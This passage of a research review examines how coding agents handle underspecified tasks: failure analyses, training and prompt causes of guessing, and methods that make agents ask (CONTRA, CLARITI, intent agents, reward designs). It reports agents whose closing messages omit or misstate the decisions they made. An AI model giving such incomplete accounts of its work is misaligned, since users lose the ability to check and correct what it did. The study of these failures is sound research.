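| Writing the code | 7.4% to 37.4% |

Requirements were the largest source of failure for most combinations. Problems with requirements or planning caused 46.7% of all runs to fail, about two thirds of the failures. This fits SWE-Clar, where supplying the missing requirements raised completion rates far more than one would expect if weak programming were the main problem.

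The method biases the result toward requirements failures, though. When an agent misses a requirement and also writes faulty code, the method counts this as a requirements failure because that mistake came first, even if the code would have failed anyway. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 46 of 50 failures, but the reviewers were applying the same rule.

The harness can change the diagnosis considerably. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved about 40% of the tasks in both Codex and Claude Code, but requirements accounted for 26.4% of its runs in Codex and 40.5% in Claude Code, while coding accounted for 23.9% and 7.4%, respectively. The harness may change what the model overlooks. It may also change how much the model writes down, which matters because the judge's diagnosis is based only on that record.

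Some evidence supports the second explanation. Zhou and colleagues found that the records covered 42% of the reference plan for constraints and testing in Claude Code, and 25% in OpenCode. Yet agents in OpenCode solved slightly more tasks on average (33.0% compared with 32.8%). Either they considered more than they wrote, or much of the reference plan wasn't necessary.

A requirements failure also doesn't mean the agent should have asked. It could probably have found some of the unstated requirements by searching the repository better. Others may have come from choices the developers made while writing the fix, which an agent with no one to ask could only guess.

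### Assumptions in the final report

Ambig-SWE, SWE-Clar and SWE-RPG base their main scores on tests of the code, so an agent gets no credit for reporting its assumptions. If the customer export wrongly leaves out deactivated customers, it fails the tests even if the agent mentioned that choice.

Elfeki and colleagues write that agents facing missing information "do not error, hedge, or escalate", although in their own results Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that a database task was impossible. Fang and colleagues provide the most direct measurement. In their study, Claude Opus 5's closing messages left out 44% of the decisions that a developer might want to check and reported the rest. But the changes in that study were small, and a closing message about a day's work would have to select from many more decisions.

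SWE-Clar's quiz offers some indirect evidence of how accurate such a report could be. For 36% of the requirements, Luna's explanation was incomplete but its code passed the tests. In one project, a filter that matched nothing was supposed to return an empty list rather than an error. Luna's code handled this case correctly, but its quiz answer described the filter without mentioning the case. A report with the same omission would leave the user unaware of a decision the agent had made in the code.

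Cases where the explanation is right but the code is wrong are more dangerous. If Luna had repeated its quiz answer about malformed data in a final report, the user would have had no reason to doubt that the program raises an error. When an agent states an assumption, the user learns what the agent meant to do, but someone still has to check that the code does it.

The comparison is imperfect because the copy of Luna that took the quiz hadn't written the code. An agent that has just finished the work may have more information about what it built. But the quiz questions named each requirement, and an agent writing its closing message gets no such prompts.

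A report is also more useful if it gives the source of an assumption. "Dates are in UTC, because the invoice export uses UTC" gives the user something to check. An agent that had only picked a default would have to leave out the reason or invent one. In its reasoning on the Django task, GPT-5.2 did note that the parameter came from a later version of the software, but a user who saw only the finished code would not know why the extra parameter was there.

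## Why agents proceed, and methods that make them ask

Many agents can identify a missing detail when their instructions require them to look for one, so a lack of ability only partly explains why they don't ask. Researchers also blame fully specified training tasks, rewards for passing tests and the absence of a user during training. Harness instructions that favour acting over asking are another likely cause. Experiments have directly tested the effect of instructions, but the training explanations are inferences, although some results fit them.

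### Training tasks, rewards and absent users

A model learns to write code partly from pairs of task descriptions and correct solutions. Wu and colleagues point out that these datasets are built on the assumption that every description is precise, so the correct response is always code. They think this is probably why models write code even when a description is obviously incomplete.

Coding agents also learn by reinforcement. The model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, typically for passing tests. Suppose nobody is there to answer questions, and a guess about a missing detail passes the tests 20% of the time. Guessing then earns an average reward of 0.2, while stopping to ask earns 0 because the run ends without finished code. Training would favour guessing even though the guess is usually wrong. If a user were there to answer, and the answer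 raised the pass rate to 80%, asking would earn more.

In a related argument, Trinh and colleagues say that developers train models on task completion and on human preferences between responses, and that neither penalises an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem. Edwards and Schuster, in *Ask or Assume*, describe current agents as "largely optimized for autonomous execution". These claims are hard to check because companies publish little about how they train their agents.

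They fit the earlier result that Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked far less often on coding tasks than in other kinds of work. Heavy training on coding tasks without a user could be part of the reason.

### Published advice to assume and continue

The evidence on instructions is more direct because OpenAI publishes prompts for its coding agents. OpenAI's 2025 *GPT-5 for coding cheatsheet* includes a sample instruction for controlling an agent's eagerness: "Do not ask the human to confirm or clarify assumptions". The stated reason is that the agent can always adjust later. *Prompting tips for coding with GPT-5*, a post on OpenAI's forum, has a fuller version in which the agent picks the most reasonable assumption, proceeds, and documents the assumption for the user afterwards.

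The prompt in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* is longer and firmer. It instructs the agent to make reasonable assumptions when details are missing and complete a working version. It twice instructs the agent not to end its turn with clarifications "unless truly blocked". The prompt also calls for a very concise closing message and mentions reporting assumptions only for code reviews, so an agent could leave its assumptions out of an ordinary closing message without clearly breaking any instruction.

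OpenAI tuned this prompt on internal evaluations that measured, among other things, "bias for action". OpenAI recommends even more autonomy when developers run their own evaluations, "though in actual usage more clarification may be desirable". It evidently recognizes that the best prompt for a benchmark without a user may not be the best one for someone using the agent.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the current guide in December 2026, is more selective. The agent should make "reasonable, reversible assumptions", state them, and stop to clarify only if the scope changes significantly, the agent is concretely blocked, the user needs to make a decision, or the next step is irreversible or destructive. Under these rules, an agent could write the customer export to a new file with dates in UTC and report both choices, but it should ask before overwriting last week's file.

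Developers who tell a model to "keep going" are often trying to prevent it from stopping early, but the instruction also discourages useful questions. According to the same guide, GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. The GPT-5.3-Codex guide warns that asking the model to announce a plan can make it stop before the work is finished.

Changing an agent's instructions can make it ask far more often. Vijayvargiya and colleagues showed this with Claude Sonnet 3.5 by rewording a prompt. Codex also asked far more often on HiL-Bench tasks when given stronger instructions and an extra tool for asking. Since both changed at once, the experiment doesn't show how much the "bias to action" wording contributes. Instructions can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any wording when questions were optional.

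Users can partly override an agent's tendency to proceed without asking. OpenAI recommends using Codex's plan mode, in which the agent gathers context and asks questions before it writes code, or telling Codex to interview the user about a rough idea. A project can also include standing instructions in a file called AGENTS.md. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (Vaughan, 2026) proposes adding rules to this file, such as asking whenever a task has no success criteria, but reports no test of them.

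Planning first doesn't help with a gap that appears only during the work, such as the 40 duplicate customers in the export. The GPT-6.2 guide describes a tool better suited to these cases, which lets the agent send the user a question while it continues with any work that doesn't depend on the answer.

### Separating detection from coding

An agent that is fixing code may not consider whether the request was complete. Edwards and Schuster therefore gave the two jobs to separate agents. A main agent explores the repository and edits the code, while an intent agent monitors the record of that work and looks for missing information.

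*Curiosity by Design* (2025) had already separated the jobs more simply. A trained classifier decides whether a prompt is clear, and a second trained model writes questions if it isn't. Because the classifier receives only the prompt, it can't detect a missing detail that emerges when the agent opens a database, while an intent agent that follows the work can.

Edwards and Schuster tested their system on shortened SWE-bench Verified issues, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in OpenHands. The June 2026 revision of *Ask or Assume* extends the result to open-weight models. The table gives the share of issues solved, as Vaughan reports it.

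| Setup | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened issue, no questions | 54.8% | – |
| Shortened issue, one agent codes and asks | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| Shortened issue, separate intent agent | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Full issue | 70.4% | 72.8% |

With Claude, the separate intent agent recovered 94% of the performance lost to missing details, compared with 41% for the single agent. The 94% is calculated as (69.4 − 54.8) / (70.4 − 54.8).

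The two-agent system asked about 68.8% of the issues, averaging three questions on each. It solved 77% of the remaining issues, while the agent that couldn't ask solved 78% of them. These figures imply that the two-agent system solved about 66% of the issues it asked about, compared with about 44% for the agent that couldn't ask.

Edwards and Schuster describe this as well-calibrated, because the system saved its questions for issues on which the agent would otherwise have struggled. But the system may be reacting to difficulty rather than missing information. Repeated failures are obvious in an agent's record, whether the request was incomplete or the bug was just hard. Testing the system on fully specified but difficult issues could distinguish between these explanations.

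Kimi K2.6 reached the same 69.4% less efficiently, asking about 87% of the issues and averaging 8.7 questions per task. The same division of labour can therefore place very different demands on the user, depending on the model.

Timing may explain part of the advantage of using a separate intent agent. The single Claude agent asked 44% of its questions late in its work, while the setup with an intent agent asked 42% early and 43% in the middle. An answer about the goal can lose most of its value well before the halfway point, so the single agent may have learned some things too late to use them.

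### Looking for questions whose answers change the program

A model can generate many questions about any request, but most of the answers would make no difference. Fang and colleagues designed CONTRA to find the questions whose answers would change what the program does. It requires no extra training.

The model first lists as many questions as it can over several rounds. In each round, it looks for questions once with the existing list and once without it, which helps it find questions it would otherwise miss. It stops after two consecutive rounds add nothing new, or when it reaches a fixed limit. It then writes two plausible answers to each question.

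Next, the model discards questions that don't concern required behaviour and questions that the request already answers. To discard a question as answered, it has to cite the text that answers it.

For each remaining question, the model writes six programs, three based on one answer and three on the other. CONTRA runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts as stable if at least two of the three programs for an answer produce it. CONTRA keeps the question if the two answers lead to different stable outputs on at least one input.

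In the customer export, the model might ask whether to include deactivated customers. Three programs would include them and three would leave them out. On a test list containing a deactivated customer, the two groups would produce different files, so the question would be kept. A question about sorting by customer number or by sign-up date would be dropped if both orders matched in every test list, even though they might differ in the company's real data. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that a failed check doesn't prove two answers equivalent.

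The two-out-of-three vote is meant to filter out bugs. An earlier method, ClarifyGPT, generates several programs from the same request and treats differences in their outputs as a sign of ambiguity. But the outputs can also differ because one program has a bug. With GPT-5-mini, only 14% of ClarifyGPT's questions matched a real gap in the request.

Finally, the model asks the remaining questions one at a time, up to five. After each answer, it reconsiders which of the others are still necessary.

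Fang and colleagues compared the methods on the short programming problems in *ClarifyCodeBench*, including the 80 complete ones. Each cell gives precision, recall and their harmonic mean, F1.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Separate intent agent | CONTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 21%, 14%, 17% | 17%, 17%, 17% | 36%, 35%, 35% |
| Grok 4.5 | 42%, 16%, 23% | 37%, 24%, 29% | 37%, 37%, 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45%, 32%, 37% | 43%, 33%, 38% | 59%, 44%, 50% |
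| GPT-5.5 | 59%, 15%, 24% | 34%, 20%, 26% | 50%, 37%, 42% |

CONTRA had the highest F1 with every model, averaging 41% compared with 27% for the intent agent from *Ask or Assume*. The intent agent did only slightly better than an ordinary prompt. These problems have no repository to explore, so the intent agent had little record of work to monitor. That may explain why separating the jobs helped less here than on SWE-bench.

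In the test of two harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B, CONTRA found 21% of the gaps, more than twice the share either harness found. It asked needless questions no more often than Claude Code did, but overall only 19% of its questions matched a real gap.

Comparing programs is the most distinctive part of CONTRA, but removing that step lowered GPT-5-mini's F1 only from 35% to 33%. F1 fell further, to 27%, when the model asked questions without reconsidering its list after each answer, and to 29% without the check for questions that the request already answers. Much of the benefit seems to come from not asking about things the agent could already know.

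Better questions improved the code only slightly. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, CONTRA's pass rate on the incomplete problems was 57.3%, compared with 56.1% for an ordinary prompt. As with GPT-5.5, the model's default choices were apparently often good enough to pass the tests.

Fang and colleagues also turned the method into a plugin for Claude Code that reviews decisions after the agent has finished. It compares the code before and after the change, lists choices the request left open, and writes a test that passes on the agent's version and fails on an alternative. In a demonstration, the agent was asked to add support for Brotli, a compression format, to the Python library Requests. Its change also advertised support for every other format that an underlying package could detect. The plugin reported this choice and four others.

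On 40 small changes to real projects, Claude Code explained what was unspecified, what it chose and what else it could have done for only 3% of the decisions in its closing messages. With the plugin, it did so for 46%. The plugin doesn't make the agent ask before coding, but it gets the agent to report many assumptions it would otherwise leave unstated, as soon as it finishes the change.

### Which missing information matters most

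CONTRA evaluates each question by its effect on a small program. Deciding what is worth asking about a bug report in a large repository requires another method. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) first measured which kinds of information agents need, then trained a model to ask for them.

Two of the researchers read the original human reviewers' explanations for 112 SWE-bench issues that the reviewers had rated as highly underspecified, and sorted the missing information into six categories. A check of 50 more issues produced no new categories.

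| Category | Example of a gap | Share of the 112 issues with this gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error information | No error message or record of where the code crashed | 65% or 33% | 0.340 |
| Implementation details | Unclear whether to change existing logic or write new code | 37% | 0.184 |
| Version and environment | No Python version | 3% | 0.163 |
| Reproduction steps | No command that triggers the bug | 12% | 0.143 |
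| Expected behaviour | No correct return value | 33% or 65% | 0.105 |
| External references | A link to documentation that no longer works | 15% | 0.065 |

Two rows have alternative figures because the paper is inconsistent. In its table of categories, error information is missing from 65% of the issues and expected behaviour from 33%, but in the main text the two figures are swapped. The appendix has too few annotated examples to settle which version is right.

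The discrepancy affects Vijayvargiya and colleagues' conclusion that the most commonly missing information is not the most valuable. Their main example is expected behaviour, which is missing from 65% of issues but has a fairly low weight. If the table is correct, error information is both the most commonly missing and the most valuable, so the example doesn't support their conclusion.

The weights come from a Shapley value analysis of the experiment in which removing random categories nearly halved the agent's success rate. Shapley values are a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among several contributors.

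Suppose an agent solves 10% of issues that include neither the error message nor the expected behaviour. It solves 30% with only the error message, 20% with only the expected behaviour and 50% with both. Adding the error message first gains 20 points, and adding it second gains 30. Its Shapley value is the average, 25 points. For the expected behaviour, the gains are 10 and 20 points, so its value is 15. The two values add up to the full 40-point improvement.

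With n categories, the calculation averages over every possible order:

φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is the success rate when the description includes the categories in S, and φᵢ is the value of category i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the categories in S come before i.

The researchers trained predictive models on 700 results to estimate success from the categories present, then calculated Shapley values from the predictions instead of running the agent on every combination. Each weight in the table is approximately that category's share of the total.

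These weights are rough. Their margins of error overlap, and they come from absolute values, which measure how strongly a category moved the prediction but not whether it helped or hurt. GPT-5's instructions for rewriting the issues also allowed it to leave in a vague description of the error or the expected behaviour if removing every mention would sound unnatural, which may have made both categories look less important than they are. It is still plausible that error messages matter most, since they often include the file and line where the problem occurs.

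### What makes a question answerable

Asking for valuable information doesn't help if the user can't supply it. To study this, Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano write questions about 500 shortened issues. GPT-5 then classified each question as answerable if only the original issue contained the answer, redundant if the shortened issue already contained it, and unanswerable if neither did.

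They found 60 characteristics that differed between answerable and unanswerable questions and grouped them into four themes.

| Theme | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for evidence the user has | "Share the stack trace" | "What is the middleware execution order?" |
| Asks for a specific value | "Which Python version?" | "What is the optimal version?" |
| Asks for as little as possible | "Provide a 10-line script demonstrating this" | "Describe your entire architecture" |
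| Asks for something the user can do or see | "Run pytest -v and share output" | "What would happen if you refactored?" |

The differences were statistically significant but small. They also depend on labels that treat the original issue as everything the user knows, which underestimates what a cooperative user can find out. For example, the judge would label a request for test output unanswerable if the issue never mentioned that output, even though a real user could run the tests and paste it. The themes are still sensible advice for writing questions.

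Asking more questions didn't reliably help. As the number of questions per issue grew, the success rate levelled off and a smaller share of the questions could be answered.

### Training a small model to ask

Vijayvargiya and colleagues used both sets of findings to train CLARITI, a version of Qwen3 8B that only writes questions. A separate coding agent receives the answers and fixes the bug. They first trained CLARITI on 3,000 shortened issues paired with suitable questions, then on another 1,000 with a reward for good questions. The training issues came from different repositories than the test issues.

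The obvious reward is whether the coding agent goes on to fix the bug. But that would require a complete agent run of up to 30 steps for every set of questions, and a failure wouldn't show what was wrong with them. The researchers instead scored the questions themselves in four stages:

- Non-redundancy: 1 minus the share of questions that the shortened issue already answers.
- Diversity: 1 minus the share of questions that are generic or repeat another question.
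- Answerability: the share of questions whose answers appear in the full issue.
- Task relevance: the average weight of the categories that the questions ask about.

The final reward is the average of the four scores, but a set of questions that falls below the threshold at any stage gets no reward, regardless of later stages. The order matters because a redundant question is easy to answer. Without the first stage, CLARITI could score well on answerability by asking for the exit code of a failed build when the issue already gives it as 1.

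The test used 250 shortened issues. A 36-billion-parameter model, Seed OSS, did the coding, and GPT-5 played the user, answering from the full issue.

| Source of questions | Issues solved | Share of questions answerable | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | – | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 34% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 37% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 37% | 3.0 |
| CLARITI before reward training | 24.2% | 38% | 1.5 |
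| CLARITI without the answerability stage | 24.4% | 34% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI without the relevance stage | 32.0% | 39% | 2.2 |
| None, with the full issue | 41.6% | – | – |

CLARITI solved three more issues than GPT-5 out of 250, so the two are effectively tied. More importantly, CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions, despite being a small model. It recovered 75% of the performance lost to missing information, compared with 69% for GPT-5.

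Error information was the subject of 26% of CLARITI's questions and 10% of GPT-5's. One shortened issue described unwanted spaces in a PDF made with the documentation tool Sphinx. CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, an example that reproduced the problem, and the software versions. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces were explicit or came from an internal spacing mechanism of the typesetting program, which someone reporting the bug would be unlikely to know.

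Without the answerability stage, the success rate fell from 36.8% to 24.4%, only two points above the rate when the agent asked nothing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent by filling its context with useless material.

The paper's figures don't fully support that explanation. Without the answerability stage, the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%. GPT-5 nano also had 34%, asked twice as many questions, and still helped the agent solve 29.6% of the issues. The version without the relevance stage received about as many useful answers per issue as the one without the answerability stage (roughly 0.86 and 0.85), but the agent solved 32.0% of the issues with it. The answerability stage clearly made a difference in this training run, but probably by improving the questions in some way that the answerability score doesn't measure.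 Repeating the training would show how much of the drop was chance.

### Rewarding questions during the work

CLARITI asks all its questions before coding begins. Trinh and colleagues instead used HiL-Bench tasks to train an agent to ask while it works. They fine-tuned one version of Qwen3 32B on 120 software tasks and another on 120 database tasks, then tested both on 30 unseen tasks of each kind.

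Ask-F1, the benchmark's score for question quality, would give the agent feedback only at the end of a task if used as a reward, so Trinh and colleagues split it into two simpler rewards. During the work, the agent earns 0.3 for each question that targets a blocker and loses 0.1 for each question that is irrelevant or repeats a resolved one. At the end, it earns a coverage reward equal to the share of blockers it asked about. If a task has four blockers and the agent asks five questions, three about different blockers and two irrelevant, its total is 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 3/4 = 1.45, compared with 0 for an agent that asks nothing.

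In a task with four blockers, an agent gains 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 for finding another blocker and loses 0.1 for a wasted question. To maximise this reward, it should ask whenever its chance of finding a new blocker is above 0.1 / 0.65, or about 15%. That threshold suits an agent that has learned to stay silent, but a developer who had to answer all those questions might want a higher one.

Although the reward doesn't depend on whether the agent completes the task, pass@3 rose along with precision and recall on the unseen tasks in both domains. Training on database tasks also improved the agent's questions and pass@3 on software tasks, and vice versa, though by less than training on the same kind of task.

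Trinh and colleagues take the transfer as their strongest evidence that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve, rather than tricks for one domain. But both domains use the same tool to answer questions, and it rejects questions that are too broad, so the model may instead have learned to phrase its questions specifically enough for the tool. That would raise precision, recall and pass@3 in both domains even if the model noticed no more gaps than before. A test with a different simulated user would help show what the model learned. The test sets are also small, with 30 tasks per domain, so each task moves the pass rate by more than three points.

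ClarifyCoder, from Wu and colleagues, changes the training examples instead of the reward. Google's Gemini rewrote programming problems to make them ambiguous, incomplete or inconsistent, and wrote a suitable question for each. Training on these examples raised the share of problems on which models asked for clarification by about 40 percentage points, and the share of good questions by about 30. When given the description that broke off after "elements in the list that", the trained model asked for the rest.

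Both experiments support the idea that agents proceed without asking because their training lacked underspecified tasks. They don't prove it, because new training can change a habit whatever its cause.

### What these methods leave unsolved

Some gaps are visible only to someone who understands the code. Vijayvargiya and colleagues report that CLARITI finds surface-level gaps but is worse than GPT-5 at connecting the symptoms in an issue to the code behind them. CONTRA is hard to use on large projects for a different reason. It writes six versions of the code for every question, which is feasible for a single function but much less so for a change that spans many files. Its plugin avoids this by waiting until the code exists, so the user reviews a decision instead of making it.

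The evaluations of CLARITI and of HiL-Bench's trained agent included only incomplete tasks, and nobody has reported how often either model would interrupt a user whose request was already complete. CLARITI does not always ask questions, though. It asked none about one issue for which GPT-5's questions were all unanswerable.

All of these methods also depend on a written record of what the user wants, and they count a question as useful only if that record contains the answer. The user who requested the customer export may never have thought about the 40 duplicates. Asking about them could be the most useful thing the agent does, but CLARITI's reward would treat the question as unanswerable, and HiL-Bench's would deduct 0.1 for it. Such training could make agents better at recovering requirements that someone has already worked out, but discourage them from asking about details nobody has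 considered yet.

A model that has learned to ask may still run in a harness that discourages asking. GPT-5.5, for example, did much worse on HiL-Bench tasks in Codex with default settings than in SWE-agent. Developers who train models to ask will probably also need to revise harness instructions that tell the models to keep going.

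## When a question is worth its cost

Developers can train or instruct an agent to ask more questions, but not every missing detail is worth asking about. A question takes a person away from other work. Pu and colleagues add that in long tasks, the agent has to wait for the reply, and a user who gets too many questions loses trust in it. If the agent asks at six in the evening and the user replies at nine the next morning, a question that takes five minutes to answer delays the export by 15 hours.

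The user may not have an answer either. *The Next Bottleneck for Coding Agents Isn't Code* (2026), which introduces a test of how well agents write software specifications, observes that non-technical users often haven't thought through such choices. Someone who has never thought about deactivated customers may find it easier to react to a finished file than to answer an abstract question. Drafts are also cheap, and in SWE-Clar, GPT-5.6 Luna built freelance projects for about ten cents each. If an agent can redo a file in two minutes, a wrong first attempt hardly matters as long as someone notices the mistake.

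But noticing gaps takes the user's time. Stack Overflow's *Dispatches from O'Reilly* (2026) describes the loop that follows a vague prompt: the user reviews the output, explains the intent again, asks for changes, reruns the tests and finds the next gap. If the agent had asked a question at the start, a ten-second answer could have replaced these steps.

Answers also help a lot when the agent can't guess the missing detail. Averaged over five models, pass@3 on LHAW's MCP-Atlas variants was 44% without questions and 73% with them, compared with 96% on the complete tasks. The average gains on the other two benchmarks were only six or seven points.

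### A rule for asking

Much of this disagreement is about quantities, so a rough calculation can help. Let c be the cost of asking, q the chance of getting a usable answer, p the chance that the agent's guess is right, and L the loss if the guess is wrong. An agent that guesses loses (1 − p)L on average. An agent that asks pays c, and if it gets no usable answer, it has to guess anyway:

expected loss without asking = (1 − p)L

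expected loss with asking = c + (1 − q)(1 − p)L

The second is smaller when

c < q(1 − p)L

so the agent should ask if this holds.

Suppose in the customer export, the agent is 80% sure the user wants deactivated customers left out. If it is wrong, a colleague will spend two hours redoing an analysis based on the file. The user gives a usable answer 90% of the time, so asking saves an average of 0.9 × 0.2 × 120 = 21.6 minutes of rework. If asking takes five minutes, the agent should ask, because the average net saving is 16.6 minutes.

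For the time zone, the agent has seen the invoice export and is 95% sure that it should use head-office time. If it is wrong, the user loses ten minutes rerunning the export. Asking saves 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 minutes on average, so a question that takes five minutes wastes more than four and a half minutes overall. These numbers are invented, but they show why an agent could reasonably ask about one detail and not the other.

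### Where the rule goes wrong

An agent has to estimate p, and it may be overconfident. If a question takes five minutes, asking about deactivated customers is only worthwhile when p is below about 95%. An agent that puts p at 97% when it is really 80% expects asking to save only 3.2 minutes, less than the question takes, so it doesn't ask. It then loses a net 16.6 minutes on average. An agent that never noticed the gap behaves as if p were 1, so it doesn't ask however large L is.

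Underconfidence causes the opposite error. An agent that puts its chance of guessing the time zone correctly at 40% will calculate that asking saves 5.4 minutes, and so it will ask, even though the invoice export makes the answer almost certain. The rule is therefore useful only to an agent that already has a fair idea of which details it is missing.

The other quantities are uncertain too. L is hard to estimate because an agent rarely knows who will use a file, and it usually grows as more work depends on the guess. The burden of asking depends on when the agent asks and how many questions the user has already answered that day. The rule also assumes that a usable answer is correct and that the agent follows it, but Luna sometimes got the right answer from its client and still wrote the wrong code.

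The rule treats q as unrelated to whether the guess is right. In practice they may be related, because users can easily confirm an obvious default but may have no answer on the unusual points where the agent is most likely to be wrong. Asking would then be less valuable than the formula suggests. But a question can also prompt a user to make a decision they had overlooked, a benefit the formula leaves out. Some losses, such as overwriting the only copy of a file, are also hard to express in minutes.

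Pu and colleagues state the same principle in words: an ideal agent asks when the expected value of the information outweighs the drawbacks of asking. They measured the value of questions but left the full calculation to future work because they had no figures for how much an interruption burdens a real person.

### How much each question gained in LHAW

Their measure of efficiency is gain per question, which is the rise in score, in percentage points, divided by the number of questions asked. The table covers 300 runs per model on MCP-Atlas, three on each of 100 variants. The question totals are approximate. The last column gives the share of runs, among those where the agent asked questions, in which a judge model found that it had asked for more clarification than it needed.

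| Model | Questions asked | Gain in pass@3 | Gain per question | Runs with over-asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 484 | 32 points | 0.07 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 207 | 31 points | 0.15 | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 186 | 32 points | 0.17 | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 162 | 26 points | 0.16 | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 139 | 21 points | 0.15 | 8% |

GPT-5.2 asked about 15 questions for each extra variant solved, more than two and a half times as many as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which asked about six. If each question takes five minutes of someone's time, each extra variant takes 75 minutes with GPT-5.2 and 30 with Sonnet.

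(Sonnet asked a question in 167 of these runs, or 56%. The 73% that Pu and colleagues give elsewhere may be the share of variants on which it asked at least once.)

They conclude that the value of clarification depends on how selectively an agent asks. The MCP-Atlas results fit this conclusion, but the coding results fit it less well. They suggest that an agent that asks too much in one kind of work may be the only one asking enough in another. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked by far the most questions and had the highest gain in pass@3 per question, 0.08, compared with 0.06 for Gemini 3 Pro and zero for Sonnet.

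Measured by the average share of bug-fix tests passed, Sonnet gained more per question on SWE-Bench Pro than GPT-5.2 did (0.15 points versus 0.03). But Sonnet's figure comes from a rise of 4.9 points and only about 33 questions. Gemini 3 Flash gained seven points without asking any questions, so Sonnet's rise may be noise.

### Telling the agent how busy the user is

Gain per question is an average, whereas an agent deciding whether to ask needs to know what the next question is worth. An experiment with personas gives some idea. Pu and colleagues added one of three notes to Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions on MCP-Atlas:

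- Supervisor: the user is sitting with the agent in a live session, waiting to answer, and the agent should not guess.
- Standard: the user is doing other work but is available, and the agent should ask if it lacks necessary information.
- Busy executive: the agent should interrupt only if going ahead would lead to a factual failure, and should make reasonable assumptions about minor details.

Without questions, Sonnet passed 39.3% of the checkpoints on average. The table shows how much this rose when it could ask.

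| Persona | Questions | Gain in checkpoints passed | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 points | 0.13 |
| No persona | 186 | 23.3 points | 0.13 |
| Standard | 241 | 23.8 points | 0.10 |
| Supervisor | 266 | 25.6 points | 0.09 |

Sonnet asked the executive less than half as many questions as it asked the supervisor, a sensible response to the stated burden of answering them. But with no persona, it asked 62 more questions than it asked the executive and scored 6.6 points higher, or about 0.11 points per additional question. Those additional questions were nearly as valuable as the ones Sonnet did ask the executive, so the note about the executive evidently suppressed many good questions.

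Going from no persona to the supervisor added another 80 questions but only 2.3 points, or 0.03 per question. A user waiting at the keyboard might still want those questions. For most users, Sonnet's ordinary instructions seem to have brought it close to the point where more questions weren't worth asking.

Sonnet also asked more when the missing detail mattered. It averaged 0.99 questions per run on outcome-critical variants with the supervisor, and 0.22 on benign variants with the executive. Pu and colleagues take this as a sign that Sonnet has quite strong intuition about which questions are required. But the two averages differ in both persona and variant, so the gap between them overstates what Sonnet could tell from the task alone, although the averages for the combinations in between changed gradually.

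The simulated user in this experiment was never actually busy and answered questions as readily in the executive setting as in the supervisor setting. The scoring also did not penalize interruptions. The results show that a sentence about the user's time can change how often an agent asks, but not which setting people would prefer.

### Gathering questions before coding

An agent can take up less of the user's time by putting several questions in one message. Suppose an interruption takes four minutes and each answer takes one more. A question that would save two minutes isn't worth asking alone, because it would take five, but it is worth adding to a message the agent is already sending, because it would then take only one. The time-zone question would save only 0.45 minutes, so it isn't worth adding even then.

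The judge in LHAW would often have marked down a message that asks several questions at once. Its most common criticism was of question quality, mainly that agents combined several questions into one, and it criticized question quality in 97% of the GPT-5.2 runs that included questions. A tangled question is hard to answer, but a numbered list of three short questions may suit a person better than three separate interruptions.

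*The Next Bottleneck for Coding Agents Isn't Code* introduces SpecBench, which tests how well an agent works out what a user wants. The agent gets a high-level request and the user's earlier conversations, and can ask a limited number of questions. It must then predict the user's design choices and write a specification, which the benchmark scores on qualities such as coverage and consistency.

Claude Code and Cursor's command-line agent usually asked as many questions as they were allowed, but asking more didn't reliably produce a better specification. Gemini's command-line agent stopped early even when instructed to continue until it was confident, and its predictions sometimes got worse with more rounds. Buddy, a tool built by SpecBench's own developers, produced the best specifications and asked the fewest questions. CLARITI matched GPT-5 with fewer, better questions.

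Buddy first lists the design decisions that matter and the main options for each. It creates simulated users from earlier conversations and has them predict what the real user would choose, then asks the real user only about the decisions that remain uncertain. This is close to estimating p for each decision and asking only when p is low. The method needs a history of conversations, which a new user wouldn't have. Even a good specification still has to be turned into working software.

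Some developers have adopted a similar routine. Siddiqi (2026) wrote *Get grilled before you write the spec* after writing about 300 specifications for agents. Siddiqi prefers a "grill-me" skill (a reusable set of instructions) to an open-ended conversation and finds that it leads to less bloat, though this is based on one developer's experience rather than measurement.

### Asking the user to approve a plan

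When the agent writes a plan first, it makes the choices and the user checks them before any code exists. The user can answer with a single word, and correcting a line of a plan takes less work than correcting a program, but the user has to spot the questionable line.

Leth (2026), in *The model will hand you a confident plan for anything*, reports that Claude Code's plans read equally well whether a choice was considered or arbitrary, and that reviewers tend to tidy a plan's details without changing its overall shape. For an app called Reckon, the agent proposed storing the user's list of categories in the app's settings, the obvious place. Leth asked what would happen if the user had two devices. The settings don't sync, so the list had to move into the app's main data, which then needed new ways to handle deletions and first-time setup.

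The plan had not marked the storage location as a choice that depended on how many devices people used. Leth noticed because of past experience with apps that sync, but a less experienced user might have approved the plan. For the export, the decision about closed accounts is easy to miss in "Query active customers and write them to CSV", because only the word "active" indicates it. "Leave out deactivated customers (your request didn't mention them)" is clearer because it states the exclusion and notes that the request didn't cover it.

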